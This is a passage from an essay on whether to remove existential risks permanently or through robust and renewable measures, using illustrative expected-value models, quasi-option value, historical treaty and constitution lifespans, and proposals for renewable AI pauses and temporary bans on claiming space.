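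This can make robust work the better choice even for people who expect the danger to last. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the risk stays at 20 per cent a century for ever, and a 10 per cent chance that it falls to 0.01 per cent after two centuries. Cutting the risk by a tenth for two centuries gains about 32.6 centuries of value on average. Continuing the cut for ever adds only about a third of a century, if the named danger contributes nothing to the low risk that remains. Making the cut permanent wouldn't be worthwhile if doing so reduced the value of the future by even a thousandth.

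### A model of the choice

The model below is an original illustration, with invented numbers. It gives a future without existential catastrophe a value of 1 and a future with one a value of 0. It compares the two approaches using these quantities:

- $r$ is the risk of catastrophe before the Foresight Horizon.
- $s$ is the total risk after it.
- $u$ is the chance that good governance takes over and removes the later risk.
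- $a$ is the fraction of the early risk that robust work removes.
- $b$ and $c$ are the fractions of the early and later risk that permanent avoidance removes for the same effort.
- $d$ is the share of all future value that permanent avoidance costs, for instance because enforcement restricts how people live and govern themselves.

With robust work, the expected value of the future is

$$(1-(1-a)r)\,(1-(1-u)s).$$

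The first factor is the chance of surviving until the horizon, and the second is the chance of surviving after it. With permanent avoidance, the expected value is

$$(1-d)\,(1-(1-b)r)\,(1-(1-u)(1-c)s).$$

Suppose the early risk is 10 per cent. Robust risk reduction removes half of it, while permanent avoidance removes 40 per cent of the early risk and half of the later risk. Permanent avoidance removes slightly less of the early risk because some of the effort goes into reaching an agreement and building an enforcer that will last.

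| Case | $s$ | $u$ | $d$ | Robust work | Permanent avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 10% | 50% | 2% | 0.903 | 0.898 |
| High later risk | 40% | 50% | 2% | 0.760 | 0.829 |
| Good governance likely, permanence free | 10% | 90% | 0% | 0.941 | 0.935 |

Robust risk reduction does slightly better than permanent avoidance in the base case, but permanent avoidance does clearly better when the later risk is high. If good governance is very likely, robust risk reduction does better even though making avoidance permanent has no downside, because good governance would probably have removed the later risk anyway.

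For small risks and costs, we can multiply out the two formulas and ignore products of small numbers. Permanent avoidance then wins, approximately, when

$$(1-u)cs > d + (a-b)r.$$

The left-hand side is the later risk that permanent avoidance would remove but good governance would leave. The right-hand side is the loss from permanent avoidance, plus the extra early risk that robust work would have removed. In the base case, the left-hand side is 2.5 per cent and the right-hand side is 3 per cent, so robust work is better. Permanent avoidance becomes better when the later risk rises above about 12 per cent. With a later risk of 40 per cent, robust work is better only if the chance of good governance is above about 85 per cent.

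Half is probably too high for $c$, however. How much an arrangement reduces the later risk depends on how much of that risk its named danger causes, how much of the danger it stops while it lasts, and how likely it is to last. Suppose the danger is a large part of today's risk but only 20 per cent of the later risk, the arrangement would stop 90 per cent of it, and there is a 60 per cent chance that the arrangement lasts long enough. Then $c$ is only about 11 per cent, and robust work comes out ahead even with a later risk of 40 per cent, by 0.760 to 0.757.

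The model also treats all futures without a catastrophe as equally good, whoever is in charge, whereas Cotton-Barratt thinks that those without good governance would mostly be worth little compared with great ones. If futures in which good governance never takes over are worth only a tenth as much as the others, robust work does better in the case with high later risk too, by 0.504 to 0.497, because much of what permanent avoidance protects is worth little. Permanent avoidance does better in that case only if those futures are worth more than about 17 per cent as much as the ones with good governance. So his guess is much more plausible for people who share his view of those futures.

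On that view, it is also very important that the arrangement doesn't make good governance less likely. An enforcer might do so by concentrating power or by stopping people from discussing the science behind its rule. If it lowered the chance of good governance from 50 to 45 per cent, the value of permanent avoidance in the last example would fall by about 8.5 per cent, more than four times the 2 per cent loss already included. A similar increase in the chance of good governance would raise the value by a similar amount.

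Robust work may also have lasting side effects. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, argues that a civilisation that deals robustly with catastrophic threats will have more resources, better coordination and more foresight when it faces threats of extinction. If robust work also removed a tenth of the later risk, its score in the table's case with high later risk would rise from 0.760 to 0.779, still well below the 0.829 for permanent avoidance. The model also ignores what people could learn by waiting, and counting that would favour the option that is easier to undo.

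### A world government that removes the threat

Removing a risk for ever can do more harm than good. MacAskill and Assadi give the example of a world government, which they call Strong World Government, that would end a 1 per cent risk of extinction from bioterrorism but make the future 5 per cent worse. They split an action's effect into existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe, and trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future will be if there is no catastrophe.

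Suppose a future without extinction or a world government is worth 100. The world government then has an existential impact of 1 and a trajectory impact of −5, so forming it lowers the expected value from 99 to 95.

A world government that removes the whole risk is better than doing nothing only if the risk is greater than the share of future value lost by having that government. But governments could do other things about the risk. Suppose the risk is 8 per cent and a world government would remove it but reduce the value of the future by 5 per cent. Out of a possible 100, the expected value would be 92 if governments did nothing, 95 with the world government, and 96 with robust work that halved the risk.

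In the example, the world government's benefit comes this century but its harm lasts for ever, so making it permanent only adds harm. A government that stepped down once the threat had passed would keep the benefit and avoid nearly all of the harm. If we ignore the harm it did before then, it would be worth forming as long as the chance that it refused to step down was below 20 per cent. MacAskill and Assadi suggest that major international treaties should include clauses requiring reauthorisation. Such a clause might help to keep that chance low, though it would help much less if the government could ignore it.

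Permanent avoidance is more valuable if the threat keeps coming back. Suppose the risk is 1 per cent in each of the next six centuries, and nearly all the value of the future comes later. Without a world government, people have about a 94 per cent chance of getting through all six. The existential impact of forming one is now almost 6, which slightly outweighs the trajectory impact of −5. With only five dangerous centuries, the existential impact would be slightly too small to outweigh it. Over such a long period, though, someone might well find a defence that didn't require a world government.

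Applying the same split to the comparison model shows how Maxipok could favour permanent avoidance even when robust work is better overall. In the base case, the expected value is 0.855 if people do nothing. Robust work adds 0.0475, all of it existential impact. Permanent avoidance has a greater existential impact, 0.0615, but a trajectory impact of about −0.018 reduces its total to about 0.043. Someone who cared only about avoiding catastrophe would choose permanent avoidance, and the future would be slightly worse on average than with robust work. Permanent avoidance would be better overall if it reduced future value by less than about 1.5 per cent instead of 2 per cent.

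## When permanence could still be the better choice

The possibility of learning more later usually strengthens the case against avoiding a risk permanently, since people can't benefit from new information if they can't act on it. But the advantage of being able to change course can be small, and a permanent rule might still be better in some situations.

### The value of waiting to learn

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that delaying an irreversible decision can be better when its results are uncertain and will become clearer with time. Economists call the benefit of waiting quasi-option value. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains it with a forest that a government could keep or turn into farmland. The government knows what the farmland would yield, but not what the forest is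 worth. Keeping the forest for good brings a total of 320 if it turns out to contain something valuable, such as genetic information, and only 60 if it doesn't. Keeping it for now and clearing it later brings 140.

If the two possibilities are equally likely, deciding today to keep the forest for ever is worth 190 on average. Waiting to find out, and clearing the forest only if it proves to be worth little, is worth 230 on average. The extra 40 comes entirely from the government being able to act on what it learns.

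People mostly use the argument for waiting against clearing forests, but it counts equally against vowing never to clear them. A government that waits still has the forest and can go on keeping it, so it gives up nothing the vow would have secured. Waiting does better whenever there is some chance that clearing will turn out to be right and the government will recognise this. A permanent ban on a dangerous technology is like the vow, and a ban that later people can lift is like waiting.

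The value of waiting supports banning a dangerous technology now and reviewing the ban later, rather than allowing it while people study it. *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) discusses a polluted lake. If the authorities stop the pollution and then learn that the lake was never in danger, they can let it resume. If they do nothing and the trout die out, another species may take over, and cleaning the water may not bring the trout back. Allowing a dangerous technology can also be irreversible, because people can rarely destroy the knowledge of how to make it.

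The value of waiting varies from case to case. The OECD chapter cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified extra conservation but mattered much less than getting the ordinary valuations right. Economists have also debated whether the result holds for choices of degree, such as how much of a forest to clear. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, in *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking*, argue that it holds more widely than most people recognise. The simple version of the result is a fair guide to a ban that people either keep or lift.

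A bigger limitation is that people may not learn much by waiting. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) distinguishes information that people can get without going ahead from information they can get only by going ahead. Biologists can test rainforest plants for medicines without felling any trees, but an oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil off the coast of California, though a few exploratory wells may be enough. Similarly, researchers could study some banned technologies in a sealed laboratory. But if the only informative test of a technology could itself kill everyone, people living under a ban might know little more about it in 500 years than they do now. Waiting would then be worth much less, unless someone invented a defence that made the technology safe to allow.

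### How reliable later judges have to be

Waiting also pays only if later people use what they learn reasonably well. The following illustration, with invented numbers, shows how well. A banned technology has an 80 per cent chance of being dangerous, in which case allowing it costs 10. Otherwise it is useful, and allowing it gains 15. Having no ban is worth −5 on average, and a permanent ban is worth 0. Under a renewable ban, later judges review the evidence and lift the ban if they think the technology is useful. They get the answer wrong with probability $e$, whichever answer is right. The renewable ban is then worth

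$$0.2\times 15\,(1-e)\;-\;0.8\times 10\,e \;=\; 3-11e.$$

The permanent ban is better than letting later judges decide only if $e$, the chance that they decide wrongly, is more than about 27 per cent.

If the loss from the danger is 1,000 instead of 10, the renewable ban is worth $3-803e$, and the threshold falls to about 0.4 per cent. Judges would have to be wrong less than once in about 270 cases, which is hard for any human institution to achieve on a difficult question.

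A ban that might last for ages would also need more than one review. Each further review is another chance to lift the ban by mistake, and the mistake may be irreversible. But founders can require more than one body to agree before anyone lifts the ban. The table gives the highest error rate at which a renewable ban is still better than a permanent one, ignoring losses from delay.

| How people can lift the ban | Danger costs 10 | Danger costs 1,000 |
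|---|---|---|
| One review by one panel | 27% | 0.4% |
| Ten reviews, one panel each | 4.6% | 0.04% |
| Ten reviews, two panels that must both agree | 21% | 1.9% |

A second panel offsets most of the harm done by repeated reviews when the danger would cause a loss of 10, and more than offsets it when the loss would be 1,000. This assumes that the panels make mistakes independently. If both rely on the same AI adviser, or live through the same war scare, the second adds little.

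So permanence looks best for an enormous danger that nobody can study safely and that has hardly any good uses. There are four further arguments for widening that category.

### If later people will judge worse than we do

If civilisation declines, or future crises make people reckless, a rule made in calmer times could protect later people from their own bad decisions. In the illustration, this corresponds to a high $e$.

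But later people would normally have to interpret, fund and police the rule. If they are foolish or cruel, they will probably do that badly too. A permanent rule protects against them only if its enforcer doesn't depend on them and so has power over them. Bad decision-makers would also make many mistakes that have nothing to do with the banned technology. Better education, a freer press and stronger courts would help with all of those mistakes, so they are usually a better use of the same effort.

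A more modest version of the argument is harder to answer. Later generations may judge as well as we do on average, but there will be many of them, and a single bad one could release a doomsday weapon. A slow procedure for lifting the ban protects well against a single lapse, because the next generation can refuse to confirm the decision. It protects much less well against a decline that lasts for centuries. Strong evidence that such a decline is coming would be a good reason to prefer permanence, but a general suspicion of one's descendants is weak evidence, since people in most periods have had it.

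### If the chance to agree will close

Fisher and Hanemann's 1986 paper introduces the idea of a critical period, after which a failure to act is hard to correct. Space settlement could create such a period for agreements. If star systems are as easy to defend as MacAskill and Assadi think, settlers who left before an agreement was made might ignore it for ever, and a ban that came up for renewal after they had gone could fail because no one could enforce it.

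People could postpone the departures, which would keep the chance to agree open without deciding what the agreement should say. This requires someone able to stop the ships, but so would a permanent ban meant to cover the settlers. So when the chance to agree may soon be lost, that is usually a reason for a temporary rule about whatever threatens it. The exception is when the chance will be lost whatever people do, for instance because one country is about to become so strong that it no longer needs to bargain. A permanent rule agreed before then may be the only one that country will ever accept.

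The talks about renewal could also collapse, leaving the technology to spread unchecked. Suppose later judges are wrong 10 per cent of the time and the danger would do 10 units of harm. A renewable ban is still better than a permanent one if the chance of collapse is below about 28 per cent. If the danger would do 1,000 units of harm and the judges are wrong only once in 1,000 cases, that threshold falls to about 0.3 per cent. The rule for what happens when countries can't agree therefore matters a great deal. If the ban lapses, failed talks could be disastrous. If it stays in force until enough countries vote to lift it, failed talks do no immediate harm, but the ban is harder to correct.

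### If the danger is worse than extinction

*Beyond Existential Risk* describes a future in which all the solar system's resources support a huge number of beings who live very long lives of excruciating suffering. MacAskill and Assadi find it fairly plausible that a future with ten times as many such beings would be ten times as bad. However bad such a future already was, it seems someone could always make it twice as bad by making it much bigger. Extinction, by contrast, removes only the value the future would otherwise have had.

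This is the strongest of the four arguments. It can raise the harm from a mistake far above 1,000, so hardly any error rate is low enough. A permanent ban on deliberately creating such a future would also give up very little, because hardly anyone could have a good reason to want one later.

Enforcing the ban is the problem, because a body that could inspect every mind around every star would have most of what it needed to create the outcome it was supposed to prevent. Suppose the chance of a hellish future is one in 1,000 without the enforcer. If the enforcer removes that chance but has a one in 500 chance of coming under the control of someone who would create such a future, it doubles the risk.

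This kind of reasoning can also lead to more extreme conclusions than most people would want to accept. MacAskill and Assadi consider the view that goodness has a fairly low upper limit, which a pleasant ordinary utopia would nearly reach, while badness has no limit. Roughly $10^{22}$ star systems are within reach, so the worst possible use of them would be more than $10^{22}$ times as bad as the best future is good. Anyone who gave that outcome more than one chance in $10^{22}$ would have to conclude that humanity's survival was bad on balance. Extinction would then be the most reliable way to avoid that outcome permanently. MacAskill and Assadi treat this as a serious problem for the view. People who think that goodness can grow as large as badness don't have to accept this conclusion, but they do have to give full weight to the excellent futures that a permanent enforcer might prevent.

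### If rivals can agree only on what to avoid

Rivals who can agree only on a shared danger have good reason to seek a treaty against it, but not necessarily a permanent one. Those who fear being trapped are often more willing to sign a temporary treaty. MacAskill's essay *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025) gives the example of Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. Intelsat began under interim agreements. Negotiations for definitive agreements started five years later, and these came into force four years after that. MacAskill says the temporary start helped to persuade countries other than the United States to join.

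One weakness of a temporary treaty is that each side may prepare for the day it ends. If both sides in a repeated game know which round is the last, each does best by cheating in that round and expects the other to cheat too. Neither then has much reason to cooperate in the round before, and by the same reasoning cooperation can break down in every earlier round. A treaty that the parties can keep renewing avoids this, since nobody knows which period will be the last. MacAskill suggests that the United States and China could limit how much new power generation they build each year, with each keeping to the limit as long as the other does.

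Both kinds of treaty depend on each side being able to see what the other is doing, and making a treaty permanent doesn't make cheating any easier to spot.

### How long lasting rules have lasted

National constitutions are the best-studied rules that people meant to last. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) puts their average lifespan since 1789 at only 17 years. *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, by the same three scholars, reports that only half last more than 19 years, the limit Jefferson wanted to impose on all of them. If the risk of collapse were constant at that rate, about one in 38 would survive a century.

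They identify ambitious executives as a principal threat, and find that wars and other crises make constitutions less stable. Constitutions last longer when more groups take part in adopting them, when they are fairly easy to amend, and when they are detailed. The American constitution is one exception, having lasted since 1789 without being strong on any of these.

Ordinary laws can last surprisingly long. *How long do policy changes matter*, by the economist Zach Freitas-Groff, covers more than 800 policies that American states had put to referendums since 1900, all with results within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. Whether such a measure passes or fails is close to random, so the two groups should be otherwise similar, and later differences between them should be due to the vote. After 100 years, just under 80 per cent of the policies that had narrowly passed were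 in force, compared with just under 40 per cent of those that had narrowly failed.

Most of the catching up happened in the first few decades, as supporters of failed measures tried again. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, found a similar pattern in votes on conserving land. Places where a referendum narrowly failed later held about 0.5 more referendums, on average, than places where one narrowly passed.

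The explanation that best fits Freitas-Groff's data is that people stopped thinking about a policy. He didn't find that they came round to it after living with it. Policies lasted less well if they affected more people directly or had received more news coverage before the vote. So most of the laws in his sample could have been repealed at any time, and survived largely because nobody looked at them again. A ban can last for a century without an enforcer that can't be removed, but its survival doesn't show that anyone still thinks it is right.

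A ban on a powerful weapon is unlikely to benefit from this kind of neglect, because governments and armies have strong reasons to keep thinking about the weapon. For example, FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that the Soviet Union was starting a massive expansion of its programme when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. Countries signed the convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. It was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons of mass destruction, according to CISSM (2013), a security studies centre at the University of Maryland.

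The Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation, in 1973 to run much of its biological weapons work. In testimony published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), Milton Leitenberg counted 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities. FAS's *Biological Weapons* estimates that the programme employed 25,000 to 32,000 people at its peak. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* describes how other countries learned the programme's full scale only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

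The convention has been in force for more than half a century, so it is a success by the measure used for constitutions. But people should also consider how long a rule has worked, because one of the convention's leading members spent nearly two decades building what it banned. The convention has no formal system for checking that members comply, and a laboratory is much easier to hide than a missile base.

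The ban on mining in Antarctica has faced less difficulty. The Madrid Protocol, signed in 1991 and in force since 1998, forbids all mineral activity there except scientific research. It has no expiry date, although people often say that it runs out in 2048. Until 2048, the countries that vote on Antarctic affairs can change it only unanimously. After that, any of them can call for a review conference. Lifting the ban would require ratification by three-quarters of them, including all 26 that had a vote in 1991, and binding rules on mining would have to be in force. If members adopt a change that has not taken effect within three years, a country can announce that it is leaving.

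This is close to the arrangement with several panels in the illustration. The ban continues by default and is hard to lift, but later people can lift it by a known procedure. Mining under such conditions would cost so much that no country has yet had much to gain by breaking the ban, so it is unclear whether it would survive strong temptation.

None of these rules had machines to enforce it. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AI could remove many of the causes that ended past regimes. The 17-year average comes from a world where presidents die and generals can be disloyal, so it is weak evidence of how long an AI-enforced constitution would last. The record is more useful on matters that better enforcement wouldn't change, such as whether rivals sign in good faith and whether anyone keeps asking if a rule still makes sense.

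Flexible constitutions probably last longer than rigid ones because people who can't amend a constitution sometimes overthrow it. That gives founders a selfish reason to allow amendments. If machines made overthrow impossible, a rigid constitution could last just as long as a flexible one, and founders would lose that reason.

### Rules that people have to renew

MacAskill prefers to keep options open by making big commitments explicitly temporary. In *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, published by Forethought, he imagines AI starting to speed up AI research so much that the leading country decides to halt work on the most advanced systems for a month. It might be able to do this alone without losing its lead. When the month ended, its leaders could extend the halt by another month if they needed more time, and then by several more. They would make each decision knowing much more than anyone knows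 today, and with better AI advice.

The same approach could apply to the world's constitution. Representatives of every country would have one month to settle matters such as the rights of AI systems and the division of space. If they ran out of time, they could adopt a temporary constitution for a year. MacAskill thinks the whole process might take months, or thousands of years if people insisted on doing all the thinking themselves.

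Starting small makes a pause much easier to begin, but frequent renewal makes it fragile. If a pause needs renewing every month and each renewal has a 99 per cent chance of succeeding, it has only about a 30 per cent chance of lasting ten years. If each period is twice as long as the one before, ten years takes only six renewals, and the chance rises to about 94 per cent. If one country pauses alone while a rival six months behind keeps working, the rival will catch up within six months. So the proposal seems realistic for a pause of a few months, but anything longer would require an agreement between the leading countries and some way of checking it.

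*How to Make the Future Better* would extend reauthorisation clauses from treaties to every major new law or institution, with a fixed period of, say, 20 years. The period could also depend on how much computation has taken place. That would make sense if AI systems did decades' worth of thinking in a few months, because a law could otherwise become badly out of date long before its review. MacAskill finds temporary commitments most attractive where nobody yet knows enough to decide well, such as on the rights of AI systems and the use of space.

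MacAskill and Assadi propose a temporary ban on settling space or acquiring resources there. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, and a country or company that claimed much of it first could turn a short technological lead into lasting dominance without fighting anyone. The ban might take effect only under certain conditions, such as the space economy reaching 1 per cent of the size of the Earth's. MacAskill also suggests a clause in new laws or treaties making any claim beyond the solar system depend on international agreement. He thinks this could meet little resistance now, because hardly anyone expects to make such claims soon.

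This may be the most promising of his proposals. Countries lose little by waiting while nobody can settle other stars, and a division of the stars might be impossible to undo. Rocket launches are also much harder to hide than germ laboratories, so countries could check that others were complying. Keeping the ban will be harder once claims become valuable, because a country close to being able to make them will have the most to gain from letting it lapse.

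### When renewal becomes entrenchment

MacAskill presents renewable pauses as a good version of lock-in escape velocity. The resemblance should worry anyone designing a pause, because a government that repeatedly wins longer terms to keep the world safe may look exactly like a successful temporary arrangement until somebody tries to end its rule.

Much depends on who decides whether to renew a pause. An agency that enforced a pause on AI would probably license most of the remaining research, so it would control much of the evidence about whether the pause was still necessary. Its staff and budget would also depend on whether the pause continued. If the agency made the decision too, outsiders could examine the question freely and still have no influence on the result. A separate body should therefore decide, and critics should have access to the same evidence as the agency.

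Renewal can also become a habit. An American president declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and his successors renewed it every year for decades, though each renewal was formally a new decision. Freitas-Groff's results suggest that this happens because a scheduled renewal doesn't make people care about something they have stopped thinking about.

A renewal vote can remove even a dictator. In 1980, under international pressure over its human rights abuses, Augusto Pinochet's government wrote a new constitution for Chile that promised a plebiscite eight years later on restoring democratic rule. Pinochet unexpectedly lost the plebiscite in October 1988. Voters chose a new president the next year, and Chile had an elected government again in 1990. The vote worked because opponents could campaign, the count was honest enough to show that he had lost, and other powerful people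 were unwilling to help him ignore the result. A ruler whose army and police were machines that obeyed him could have ignored it without their help.

People also have to decide what happens to a rule if nobody acts. If it lapses unless renewed, those who benefit from it have to keep making their case. This protects well against entrenchment, but it also makes it easy to lose a vital ban by accident. In the illustration, a ban on something with a harm of 10 can safely lapse by default if the chance of failing to renew it is modest. For a danger with a harm of 1,000, it would be safer to copy the Antarctic ban, which stays in force unless many countries agree to lift it. The founders would then have to decide how many countries must agree. If they required every country's consent, any government that gained from the enforcer's power could keep the ban in place for ever.
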